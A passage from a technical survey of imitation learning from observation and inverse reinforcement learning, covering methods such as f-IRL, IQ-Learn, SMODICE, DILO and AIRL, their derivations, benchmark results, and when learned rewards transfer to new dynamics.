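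| GAIfO | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| MAHALO | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| OPOLO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CILO | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UfO | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

(For MAHALO on Swimmer, Gavenski and colleagues print a score of 0.02, but the returns they report give 0.24.) Three of the five methods are at or near the teacher's level on every task, so these benchmarks no longer separate the best methods. The 10,000 episodes measure how a trained agent copes with new starting states, not how much results vary between training runs. Scores above 1 don't indicate better matching, because a learner with exactly the teacher's state-action occupancy would earn the same return as the teacher.

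### f-IRL: a reward separate from the classifier

f-IRL takes either expert states or a density over states that a designer has written down. It keeps a reward network r_θ(s) apart from the classifier and minimises

L(θ) = Σ ρ_θ(s) f(ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s)),

where ρ_θ is the state occupancy of the entropy-regularised policy for r_θ, here without discounting over an episode of T steps. The convex function f, with f(1) = 0, determines which divergence L measures. For example, f(u) = u log u gives the forward divergence KL(ρ_E‖ρ_θ), and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse divergence KL(ρ_θ‖ρ_E).

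Theorem 4.1 of Ni and colleagues gives the gradient of L with respect to the reward's parameters. The derivation has three steps:

1. If ρ_θ(s) rises slightly, L changes at the rate h(u) = f(u) − u f'(u), where u = ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s). For the forward divergence h(u) = −u, and for the reverse divergence h(u) = 1 − log u.
2. The policy produces a trajectory τ with probability proportional to p(τ) exp(Σₜ r_θ(sₜ)/λ), where p(τ) depends only on the dynamics. When θ changes, the average of any quantity g(τ) therefore changes at the rate cov(g, Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ))/λ.
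3. Since ρ_θ(s) is the average share of steps spent in s, combining the first two steps gives

∇L(θ) = (1/(λT)) cov( Σₜ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ),

with the covariance taken over the learner's trajectories.

Gradient descent raises the reward along trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more often than the learner does. For the reverse divergence, multiplying ρ_E by a constant changes every h by the same amount and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the designer's density need not add up to 1.

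For a single trip from the depot, with T = 1, λ = 1 and separate rewards for states 1 and 2, the gradient of the forward divergence is p − 0.8 for r(1) and 0.8 − p for r(2). Starting from zero rewards and p = 2/3, each update raises r(1) and lowers r(2) by the same amount, until p = 0.8 and r(1) − r(2) = ln 2. The gradient is then zero but the rewards are not, whereas in GAIfO the reward itself goes to zero. A new agent that optimises r_θ from scratch, with the same entropy bonus, will go to state 1 with probability 0.8.

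The second step of the derivation is exact only if the dynamics are deterministic, because the formula lets the policy favour lucky outcomes as well as good actions. Suppose a state has a single action, which leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the expert happened to land in state 1 in 60 percent of the recorded visits. The learner lands there half the time whatever the reward, so the gradient for r(1) stays at −0.1 and r(1) grows without limit. Maximising a likelihood that accounts for the dynamics would leave r(1) unchanged, because no choice depends on it.

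In each training round, an entropy-regularised learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains on the current reward. A classifier then estimates the ratio ρ_E/ρ_θ, and a gradient step updates the reward. If the designer supplied a density, a density estimate replaces the classifier. Ni and colleagues do not train the learner to convergence in each round. In their experiment with designed densities, they ran SAC for ten episodes per round and kept its networks from one round to the next.

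They also changed the gradient for high-dimensional robots by computing the covariance over an equal mixture of learner and expert trajectories, because the learner's own trajectories contain little useful information when it is far from the expert. The resulting gradient is biased until the two distributions match.

Their main comparison gave each method 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories on four simulated robots. Every method learned a reward or classifier on states alone. The table shows the learner's return as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over three runs, for 1 / 4 / 16 trajectories. MaxEnt IRL fits the expert's whole trajectories instead of its state occupancy, and f-MAX-RKL is an adversarial method.

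| Robot | f-IRL, forward divergence | MaxEnt IRL | f-MAX-RKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.91 |
| Walker | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.49 / 0.49 / 0.47 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Ant | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.65 / 0.62 |

AIRL, which builds a reward into its classifier, never scored above 0.19, even after extensive tuning. On three of the robots, f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL perform about equally, so the choice of divergence hardly matters there. f-IRL's clear advantage is on Ant with one trajectory, and it almost disappears with 16.

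Ni and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the rewards learned from one trajectory. These policies earned 0.93 of the expert's return on Hopper, 0.88 on Walker, 1.02 on HalfCheetah and 0.82 on Ant, about the same as the original policies. Policies trained the same way on MaxEnt IRL's rewards earned 0.93, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.79. The rewards are therefore reusable in the environment where the algorithms learned them.

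### Maximum likelihood in a single loop

The likelihood objective of Zeng and colleagues, which needs no recorded actions if the reward depends only on states, also gives a separate reward. Its gradient is the expert's discounted sum of ∇r minus the learner's. Their algorithm needs the expert's states and access to the environment. In each round it does the following:

1. It evaluates the current policy under the current reward, with the entropy bonus included.
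2. It replaces the policy with the softmax of the resulting action values.
3. It samples one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory, and moves the reward's parameters by a small step along the difference between their discounted sums of ∇r.

A state's reward rises when the expert's trajectory visits the state more than the learner's does. Unlike f-IRL, the algorithm needs no classifier or density estimate, because it compares averages of ∇r instead of density ratios.

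The policy is never fully optimal for the current reward, so the gradient is slightly wrong. Zeng and colleagues control this error by updating the reward more slowly than the policy. Each round of policy improvement shrinks the gap between the current and optimal action values by a factor of γ, and each reward update widens it by an amount proportional to the update's length. If the step length is proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average gap between the current and optimal policies and the average squared gradient both fall as 1/√K. This was the first such guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning with nonlinear rewards.

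If the reward is a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, so the learned reward may be far from the best one. If the reward is linear in known features, the likelihood is concave and any point with zero gradient is a global maximum. The proof also assumes that, under every policy, the agent can reach every state and does not cycle with a fixed period. The running example fails both conditions, because the driver who always takes action a never visits state 2 and returns to the depot at every even step.

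Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm with a single expert trajectory on five simulated robots, averaging over six runs. They also tested a version whose reward depends on actions, so it uses the expert's actions too.

| Robot | f-IRL | Likelihood, states only | Likelihood, states and actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
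| Walker | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Access to the actions improved scores by 1 to 7 percent on three robots and lowered them on the other two. This fits the earlier finding that in robots of this kind a transition nearly determines the action. The scores of f-IRL and the state-only likelihood method differ by about 3 percent or less on every robot, so the likelihood method's simplicity and guarantee are stronger reasons to choose it than its scores. Both methods need a simulator or a real robot to train on, which Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation.

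### IQ-Learn without actions

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the separate reward altogether. They learn only the action values Q, which determine both the policy, through the softmax, and a reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). The algorithm chooses Q to maximise

Σ d_E(s,a) φ(r(s,a)) − (1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s),

where the concave function φ keeps the reward from growing without limit. The expert's actions appear only in the first sum. In the state-only variant, the algorithm draws the action from the learner's current policy instead, in the states that the expert visited.

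To see what reward this gives, hold the policy fixed and choose the best r(s,a) for each state and action. The condition is φ'(r(s,a)) = ρ(s)/ρ_E(s), which does not depend on the action, so the solution is a reward on states. With Garg and colleagues' usual choice, φ(r) = r − r²/(4α), it is

r(s) = 2α(1 − ρ(s)/ρ_E(s)).

This reward, like GAIfO's, is a function of a density ratio and is zero where the learner matches the expert. It differs from zero only because the entropy bonus prevents a perfect match. For an expert with p = 0.8 and λ = 1, the true difference r(1) − r(2) is 1.39. With α = 1 the method settles at p = 0.74 and a difference of 0.73, and with α = 10 at p = 0.79 and a difference of 1.26. A larger α gives a more accurate reward, but the algorithm must estimate it from a smaller mismatch.

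Garg and colleagues prove that D_f(ρ‖ρ_E) − H(π) never rises from one step to the next in an idealised version of the algorithm, which solves for the best Q before each policy update. The proof does not extend to the practical algorithm, which updates the policy at every gradient step.

IQ-Learn's state-only variant earned 2,507 on Hopper from one demonstration and 3,465 from ten. With actions, IQ-Learn earned 3,546 from one demonstration, about the same as the expert. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the state-only variant earned 20 from one demonstration, with a spread of 102, and 220 from ten. Missing actions therefore reduced performance more here than in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. Garg and colleagues also warn that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, because the method computes them from Q.

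### Offline methods: occupancy matching as a value problem

All the methods so far except MAHALO let the learner act in the environment. A learner that can't do this needs a second dataset that includes actions, as Burnwal and colleagues note. This dataset can come from any policies, including poor ones. Let d_O(s,a) be the share of its samples with action a in state s, and ρ_O(s) the share in state s.

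SMODICE, which Ma, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2022, aims to minimise KL(ρ‖ρ_E). This divergence equals KL(ρ‖ρ_O) + Σ ρ log(ρ_O/ρ_E). The first term is at most KL(d‖d_O), since comparing actions as well as states can only increase a divergence. Replacing it with this upper bound turns the problem into

maximise Σ d(s,a) R(s) − KL(d‖d_O), with R(s) = log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_O(s)),

over all d in the occupancy polytope. A classifier trained once, on the expert's states and the dataset's states, estimates R. Both sets are fixed, so there is no adversarial loop.

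The flow constraints still contain the unknown dynamics. To remove them, attach a multiplier V(s) to the constraint for each state and collect the terms that contain d(s,a). Each one has the coefficient

e(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

The maximum of Σ d e − KL(d‖d_O) over probability distributions d is log Σ d_O exp(e), so what remains is a problem in V alone:

minimise (1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) + log Σ d_O(s,a) exp(e(s,a)).

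The learner can estimate both terms by averaging over starting states and over the dataset, without interacting with the environment. The optimal occupancy is d(s,a) ∝ d_O(s,a) exp(e(s,a)), where d_O is the dataset's occupancy, so the learner obtains its policy by imitating the dataset's actions, weighting each state-action pair by exp(e(s,a)).

SMODICE can only choose actions that the dataset contains, because KL(d‖d_O) is infinite otherwise. It also assumes that the dataset visits every state the expert visits. To match the expert, the learner also needs the dataset to contain the actions that lead from one of the expert's states to the next. For example, if state 1 is in the dataset only because some drives started there, and the drives always take c at the depot, the learner cannot reach state 1 from the depot.

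Even with full coverage, the upper bound pulls the learner towards the dataset. In the running example, suppose the dataset goes to state 1 with probability 0.2 and the expert with probability 0.8. In the exact solution, the log-odds of p are one third of the way from the dataset's value to the expert's, so p = 0.39. A weight of 1/3 on the penalty would give the expert's 0.8, but the right weight depends on the environment, and the learner has no obvious way to find it.

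The reward R does not change during training, but it depends on the dataset as much as on the expert. If the dataset's drivers go to state 1 with probability 0.9, R(1) is −0.12 and R(2) is 0.69. An agent that optimised only this reward would always go to state 2, which the expert visits on one trip in five.

DILO (Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) does not use the classifier. It treats a pair of successive states (s,s') as a single state, from which action a' leads to the pair (s',s''). It then compares two mixtures, one of the learner and the dataset q and the other of the expert and q, with weight 1−β on q in both. Because both mixtures include q, the comparison stays finite on all of the dataset's transitions.

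The steps are the same as before. With a multiplier V(s,s') for each pair and e = γV(s',s'') − V(s,s'), the problem becomes

minimise β(1−γ) E_start[V] + E_mix[f*(e)] − (1−β) E_q[e].

E_start averages over starting pairs, E_mix over the expert's mixture and E_q over the dataset. The function f* is the convex conjugate of the f that defines the divergence, f*(y) = maxᵤ (uy − f(u)). An action affects e only through the state it leads to, so three successive expert states are enough without the expert's actions. This holds exactly when the dynamics are deterministic. With random dynamics, e should contain the average of V over s''. Since f* is convex, using a single outcome instead makes the second term too large.

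DILO learns a policy and a value function V on pairs of states, and does not recover a reward. It learns V in all the states the expert visited, even those missing from the dataset, but it still needs the dataset to learn which action leads to which state. Because V includes future consequences under the current dynamics, it cannot serve as a reward under different dynamics.

MAHALO's scores on the robots above show how much offline methods can depend on the second dataset. Gavenski and colleagues attribute the scores to MAHALO's need for external data with specific characteristics.

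### How much data is enough

Zeng and colleagues' guarantee bounds the number of optimisation rounds, but not the number of episodes of experience or expert trajectories. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, gave the first bounds on episodes and trajectories for large state spaces. Their algorithm, FAIL, handles tasks with a fixed length of H steps and learns a separate policy for each step, starting with the first.

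To learn a policy for step h, the learner runs the policies it has already learned for the earlier steps, takes a uniformly random action and records the next state. It weights each outcome by Kπ(a|s), where K is the number of actions, to estimate the next-state distribution of every policy π in a candidate set Π from the same batch of episodes. It then picks the candidate whose next states are hardest to distinguish from the expert's using a fixed class F of test functions. The weights have a second moment of at most K, so reaching accuracy ε with failure probability δ takes about K log(|Π||F|/δ)/ε² episodes per step, a bound that does not depend explicitly on the number of states.

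Errors accumulate from step to step. Let Δₕ be the largest difference, over functions in F, between the learner's and the expert's averages at step h. Suppose that, for any function in F, its expected value one step later under the expert's policy is within η of another function in F. If the learner used the expert's policy at step h, the next difference would be at most Δₕ + 2η. Estimation adds about ε per step, so the differences grow at most linearly with h. If the true reward is a function of the state in F, the total loss in return is at most about H²(ε + 2η)/2. The method can therefore perform poorly on long tasks, or when functions in F cannot closely approximate these expected values. It returns a separate policy for each of the H steps and does not infer a reward.

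The factor K arises because the actions are missing. Suppose that one of K buttons leads to a good state, the rest lead to a bad one, and the expert always reaches the good state. One demonstration with the action shows which button to press. Without the action, the learner must try (K+1)/2 buttons on average, or about 500 if K is 1,000, however many demonstrations it sees. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021), in *MobILE*, prove an exponential gap of this kind between imitation with and without recorded actions. Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics and adds a bonus for transitions that the model predicts poorly, so that the learner explores until it finds the actions that reproduce the expert's states.

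## When a learned reward gives the right behaviour under new dynamics

f-IRL and the likelihood method return a reward that can train a new agent in the environment where the expert acted. In that environment, though, copying the expert would do as well. An inferred reward is worth having when the environment changes, but it then works only if the algorithm returned the right member of the consistent set, because rewards that agree under the old dynamics can disagree under new ones.

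### How a reward on actions absorbs the dynamics

Take any function Φ of states, called a potential, and pay the agent an extra γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for each step from s to s'. Over a trajectory the payments cancel in pairs:

Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀).

Every policy's return from a given start state changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. This holds under any dynamics because the sum of the added rewards contains no transition probabilities. Fu and colleagues credit the result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who published it in 1999 together with a converse, that without knowledge of the dynamics, no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies.

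The trouble starts when one writes the shaped reward as a function of state and action. The payment then becomes an average over next states:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s).

The training dynamics P are now part of the reward. If the dynamics change to P̃, correct shaping would use P̃, and r' is wrong by

γ Σ (P(s'|s,a) − P̃(s'|s,a)) Φ(s').

Suppose the driver's true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, and let Φ be the same function. With γ = 1/2, the shaped reward is 1/2 for taking a or b and 0 in state 1, and it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. Now suppose the destinations are swapped, so that a and b lead to state 2 and c leads to state 1. The driver would switch to c, but an agent trained on the shaped reward still takes a or b and gets none of the true reward.

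Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 identifies the reward only up to shaping, so any method that learns an unrestricted r(s,a) from one environment can produce the wrong behaviour under new dynamics, even when the demonstrations include actions.

### AIRL's classifier

AIRL tries to remove the shaping by building a reward into the classifier. It alternates, as GAIfO does, between training a classifier and improving the policy, but the classifier has the form

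D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / (exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s)).

Here π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm inserts into D, and f is the function it trains. The learner's reward, log D − log(1−D), simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Its sum over a trajectory is the return under f plus the entropy bonus with λ = 1.

When the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere, as GAIfO's does. In GAIfO the reward is then empty. In AIRL an output of 1/2 means that exp(f) equals the expert's action probability, so

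f = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

and f still describes the expert's behaviour.

An unrestricted f encodes the demonstrator's action probabilities, which can be wrong under new dynamics. Suppose a driver takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 because r(1) − r(2) = 2 ln 2. Then f consists of the logarithms of these probabilities. If roadworks divert a to state 2, so that only b leads to state 1, an entropy-regularised agent that optimises f keeps the old probabilities and reaches state 1 on 40 percent of trips, whereas the driver would take b half the time.

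Fu and colleagues therefore restrict f to

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

so that h can absorb the shaping and g can serve as the reward. Their Theorem C.1 says that this works if the dynamics are deterministic, all states are linked and the true reward depends only on the state. The proof sets f equal to Q − V:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) for every possible transition.

Moving the terms in s to one side shows that V(s') − h(s') must be the same for all next states of s. Because chains of linked states connect every state, this difference is the same everywhere, so h equals V up to a constant and g equals r up to a constant. With random dynamics, f is only a one-sample estimate of Q − V, and the theorem does not apply.

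### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward r' disentangled, with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics, if r and r' have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. They prove (Theorem 5.1) that r' is disentangled for all dynamics if r and r' depend only on the state, the training dynamics link all states, and r' gives the expert's policy under those dynamics.

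The proof uses the entropy-regularised expert. Two rewards give such an expert the same policy exactly when their action values differ by a function of the state, Q' = Q − f(s). The values then satisfy V' = V − f. Putting both into the definition of Q gives

r'(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s) for every action a.

As before, the right side must be the same for every action. This makes f constant when all states are linked, subject to Cao and colleagues' correction for random outcomes. Then r' equals r plus a constant, so it gives the same policy as r under any dynamics.

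The theorem applies to a state-only reward regardless of which algorithm learned it. It covers rewards learned by f-IRL, which uses only the expert's states, and by AIRL, whose classifier needs the expert's actions to evaluate π(a|s). It does not cover an exactly optimal expert, because two rewards can have the same optimal actions without satisfying Q' = Q − f. For example, if a driver always goes to state 1, we can infer that r(1) is at least r(2), but not how large the difference is.

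Theorem 5.2 is the converse claim that a reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is false as stated. Shaping a true reward r(s) with Φ = r gives r'(s,s') = γr(s'), which rewards the agent for arriving in a state instead of for being there. The shaping terms telescope as before, so r' has the same optimal policies as r under all dynamics, yet it depends on the next state. It also satisfies the theorem's premise, because its action values are Q(s,a) − r(s).

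Fu and colleagues' proof refutes only one particular reward, which is a weaker result than their theorem. They take an environment with a start S and two destinations, A and B, that both lead back to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. They move this reward onto the actions that leave S, swap where those actions lead, and observe that the agent now goes to B. This failure comes from writing a shaped reward as r(s,a).

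For rewards r'(s,a) the theorem is true, and a different argument proves it. Under dynamics in which all of a state's actions lead to the same next state, an expert with a state-only reward chooses uniformly, and r'(s,a) gives the same behaviour only if it is equal for all actions. For rewards that may depend on the next state, the correct conclusion is that r' must be the true reward plus shaping. If there are at least as many actions as states, we can choose dynamics in which, from each state, some action leads with certainty to each state, including itself. The condition Q' = Q − f then becomes r'(s,s') = r(s) + γf(s') − f(s) for every pair of states.

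### What a state-only reward gets wrong in the running example

The running example lacks the linked states that Theorem 5.1 requires. With λ = 1 and p = 0.8, every state-only reward with r(1) − r(2) = 1.39 fits the log. For example, if r(1) = 1.39 and r(2) = 0, then r(0) = 0 and r(0) = 10 both fit, because the driver is at the depot on every even step whichever road he takes.

If state 0 gains a fourth action that stays there, an entropy-regularised agent with r(0) = 0 chooses it 28 percent of the time, and one with r(0) = 10 chooses it 97 percent of the time. An agent without the entropy bonus either always stays or never does. If the true r(0) is 0 but the algorithm returned 10, the agent without the bonus stays in state 0 forever and earns nothing, while driving to state 1 would earn a normalised return of 0.46.

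The extra 10 at the depot matches shaping with a potential of −13.3 in state 0 and −6.7 in states 1 and 2, except when the agent stays put. This shaping adds 10 on a trip out and nothing on the way back, exactly as the state-only reward does. For staying put at the depot, shaping would add 13.3 − 6.7, or about 6.7, but the state-only reward still adds 10. The surplus of 3.3 for each wait changes the behaviour.

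The other failure occurs when the true reward depends on actions. Suppose the driver earns ln 7 for road a, nothing for b and ln 2 for c, with no reward in states 1 and 2 and λ = 1. He takes the roads with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so again p = 0.8. A state-only fit to the log assigns state 1 a reward 1.39 higher than state 2. This fit matches the log exactly, but it can fail even without the added wait action.

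If road a is rerouted to state 2, the driver still takes it on 70 percent of trips because he likes the road itself, and he now reaches state 1 on only 10 percent. The state-only reward predicts that he will take b half the time to reach state 1. An agent that optimises this reward without an entropy bonus always takes b, the only road that gives the driver no reward. Always taking a would give a normalised return of 1.30.

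Recorded actions would have exposed this mistake, because no state-only reward makes a seven times as likely as b when both lead to the same state. But they do not always help. They cannot distinguish a driver who pays a toll of ln 2 on road c from one who prefers state 1 by 1.39. After a is rerouted, the first driver reaches state 1 on 40 percent of trips and the second on 50 percent.

### Rewards on transitions

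A transition reward r(s,s') can include shaping and still give the right behaviour, but only if the discount factor stays the same. Suppose the true reward is 1 in state 1, with γ = 1/2, and we shape it with the potential Φ(1) = 4 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then 2 for entering state 1 and −3 for leaving it. At γ = 1/2 the return from entering and leaving is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is correct. At γ = 0.9 it is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, so the agent goes to state 2 instead.

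Skalse and Abate prove the general version in their Theorem 54. If a model of the expert predicts the same behaviour with or without reward shaping, then two rewards that fit that behaviour can have different optimal policies under another discount factor, provided that the choice of action matters in at least one state. A modified form of Theorem 5.2 therefore holds, in which a reward that must transfer to every discount factor as well as to all dynamics can differ from a state-only true reward only by a constant.

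Next-state redistribution is a second ambiguity, and a change of dynamics exposes it at once. Two rewards differ by redistribution under P if

Σ P(s'|s,a) r₁(s,a,s') = Σ P(s'|s,a) r₂(s,a,s') for every s and a.

Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. A reward of 5 for landing in state 1 and −5 for landing in state 2 averages to zero, so it is indistinguishable from no reward. If the odds shift to 60:40, the average becomes 1. With rewards of 500 and −500, the same shift makes the average 100, so even a small change in the dynamics can cause an arbitrarily large error.

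Redistribution can give any reward to transitions that never occur in training, because they have probability zero. When the depot gains its wait action, a learned transition reward needs a value for r(0,0), but the log contains no evidence about that value. A neural network will still return a number, which depends on its architecture and starting weights.

A reward that doesn't depend on actions has much less of this freedom. For a reward r(s,s'), a change at state s must average to zero under every action. Such changes form a space of dimension |S| − rank(Pₛ), where the rows of Pₛ are the actions' transition probabilities. If the actions can separate all the possible next states, only the unseen transitions remain free. In the running example, a reward on transitions therefore transfers to any rearrangement of the roads at the same discount, as long as the true reward is also on transitions.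 Successive state pairs are enough to fit it. The causal entropy argument from the state-only case still applies, so an entropy-regularised expert with such a reward must have the most random policy among those that match the pairs.

### The impossibility result and what it leaves open

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 52 applies to any model of the expert under which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts. If the new dynamics differ from the old at even one state and action, there are two rewards that fit the same behaviour under the old dynamics but have different optimal policies under the new.

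Let P and P̃ differ at the pair (s,a). Their next-state probabilities at (s,a) each sum to 1, so neither set is a multiple of the other. Some function δ of the next state therefore averages to 0 under P and to 1 under P̃. Adding Mδ to the reward for (s,a) changes nothing in training, but under the new dynamics it adds M to that action's expected reward, and M can be any number.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards after removing shaping, redistribution and differences of scale. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 is the maximum. They prove (Theorem 53) that for every observed policy, the set of rewards consistent with it contains pairs whose distance under the new dynamics is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, even if the dynamics barely changed.

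The construction needs a reward that depends on the next state, so it does not apply to a reward r(s), and restricting the reward removes the obstacle. The restriction brings its own conditions, which depend on the class of rewards:

| Reward class | Differences that an entropy-regularised expert's policy cannot reveal | When they are harmless under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| r(s,a,s') | shaping and redistribution | not in general |
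| r(s,a) | shaping averaged over the old dynamics | if Φ has the same expected value as before after each action |
| r(s,s') | shaping, unseen transitions, and redistribution among next states that the actions cannot separate | if the discount is the same and every new transition's reward is determined |
| r(s) | a constant, plus shaping whose expected value was the same for all actions | always for the constant; for the rest, only if the new actions also lead to equal expected values |

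Each row also assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. The driver who likes road a for itself violates the last two.

### The rank condition of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the linking condition too restrictive and hard to verify, and they propose a replacement. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, averaged over its actions, and let I be the identity matrix. They state that a state-only reward that AIRL recovers is disentangled for all dynamics if

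rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

with γ approaching 1, and that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. It is neither.

Their proof begins with the equation from Theorem 5.1, b(s) = γ Σ P(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s), which holds for every action, where b(s) = r'(s) − r(s). They average this over the expert's choices to get b = (γP − I)f, then set b to zero and solve (γP − I)f = 0. If the matrix has rank |S| − 1, the solutions form a line, which becomes the line of constant functions as γ approaches 1. They conclude that f is constant, and therefore so is b.

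Setting b to zero assumes what the proof is meant to show, since b is the error in the learned reward. The averaged equation does not constrain f, because every f satisfies it with b = (γP − I)f. The constraint came from requiring b to be the same for every action, and averaging removed that requirement.

The rank condition can hold even when behaviour doesn't determine the reward. In an environment where three states form a ring and the only action moves one place clockwise, P − I has rank 2, as required. But the agent never makes a choice, so every reward fits its behaviour, and AIRL could return any of them. The running example has the same problem. For any driver who uses all three roads, P − I has rank 2, yet r(0) = 0 and r(0) = 10 both fit the driver's behaviour.

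The condition tests whether there is only one set of states that the expert never leaves once it enters. This is not directly related to what we can infer from the expert's choices.

The stated condition that γP − I has rank |S| − 1 cannot hold when γ < 1. The eigenvalues of γP have absolute value at most γ, so γP − I is invertible and has rank |S|, even when γ is 0.999.

The condition is not necessary either, and a matrix from an earlier paper with the same argument shows why. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider

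P = (1, 0, 0; 1/3, 1/3, 1/3; 0, 0, 1),

in which the two outer states are traps and the middle one leads to all three with equal probability. They note that it links all states but that P − I has rank 1, and they conclude that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward there. This depends on where the thirds come from. If the middle state has three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, then f must be equal at all three states, and the reward is determined up to a constant. If it has one action with a random outcome, nothing is determined. Both environments have the same P, so no condition on P alone can decide the matter.

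Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also show that the rank condition nearly always holds in large random environments. They draw each row of P uniformly from all probability distributions and prove that P − I then has exactly one singular value of zero, with the rest close to 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states give the same result. Although the theorem may well be right, it cannot support their conclusion that when AIRL fails to transfer, the cause is the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it and not the method itself.

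The earlier paper gives a separate reason to blame the inner algorithm, arguing that training the policy with SAC adds an unwanted term to the learned reward. This term is γα times the expected log probability of the next action, where α is SAC's entropy weight. It arises because the derivation includes an entropy bonus in the learned reward's action values but not in the true reward's. The term disappears when the assumptions are consistent. If the expert is exactly optimal and there are no ties, it takes each chosen action with probability 1, so the log probability is zero. If the expert is entropy-regularised, the bonus appears in both sets of action values and cancels.

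### Learning from several environments

If one environment leaves shaping undetermined, a second can resolve it, because shaping averaged over one set of dynamics is not usually shaping under another. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test. Two entropy-regularised experts share a reward r(s,a) but act under dynamics P₁ and P₂, with discounts γ₁ and γ₂. Cao and colleagues' formula expresses r through either expert's policy and value function, and equating the two gives

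[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

This is a linear system with one equation for each state-action pair and 2|S| unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues gave an equivalent condition, but it quantified over all pairs of functions and was hard to check.

With the original roads and a second environment in which b leads to state 2, the rank is 4, one short of the required 5. The record still allows a common shift of the three road rewards and a separate common shift of r(1) and r(2). If instead a leads to state 2, b leads to state 1 and c stays at the depot in the second environment, the rank is 5 and only a constant remains undetermined.

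Rearranging the roads more times would never supply the missing rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can determine the reward when part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions, as weather and stock prices do. The driver's alternation between being at the depot and being out is also independent of his actions, as long as he cannot wait.

A reward that the demonstrations don't fully determine may still give the right behaviour in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove (Theorem 11) that every reward that fits two experts gives the optimal policy in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. They state this condition as a comparison of two matrix ranks. Experts on the original roads and on the version with b diverted meet the condition for every other rearrangement of the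 roads, but not for an environment where the driver can wait.

The experiments agree with the theory. In a grid with wind whose direction the agent can't control, the data never determined the reward, but four experts under different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution. In a model of a firm's investment, the rank was 552, but 799 was needed. Rewards learned from two firms facing small random shocks still gave the right policy for a firm facing shocks 15 times as large. Restricting the reward to a combination of three known features (sales, capital and investment) let the data determine it exactly.

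If two experts have the same dynamics but different discount factors, their policies determine a reward r(s,a) up to a constant under the same condition on the dynamics that lets one expert determine a state-only reward r(s).

### When the demonstrations are finite

Because rank is either full or not, a full rank can be misleading when the data are inexact, as they always are. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with an example that has two states, two actions and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75, so the expert's choices reveal nothing about the reward. In the second, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small β.

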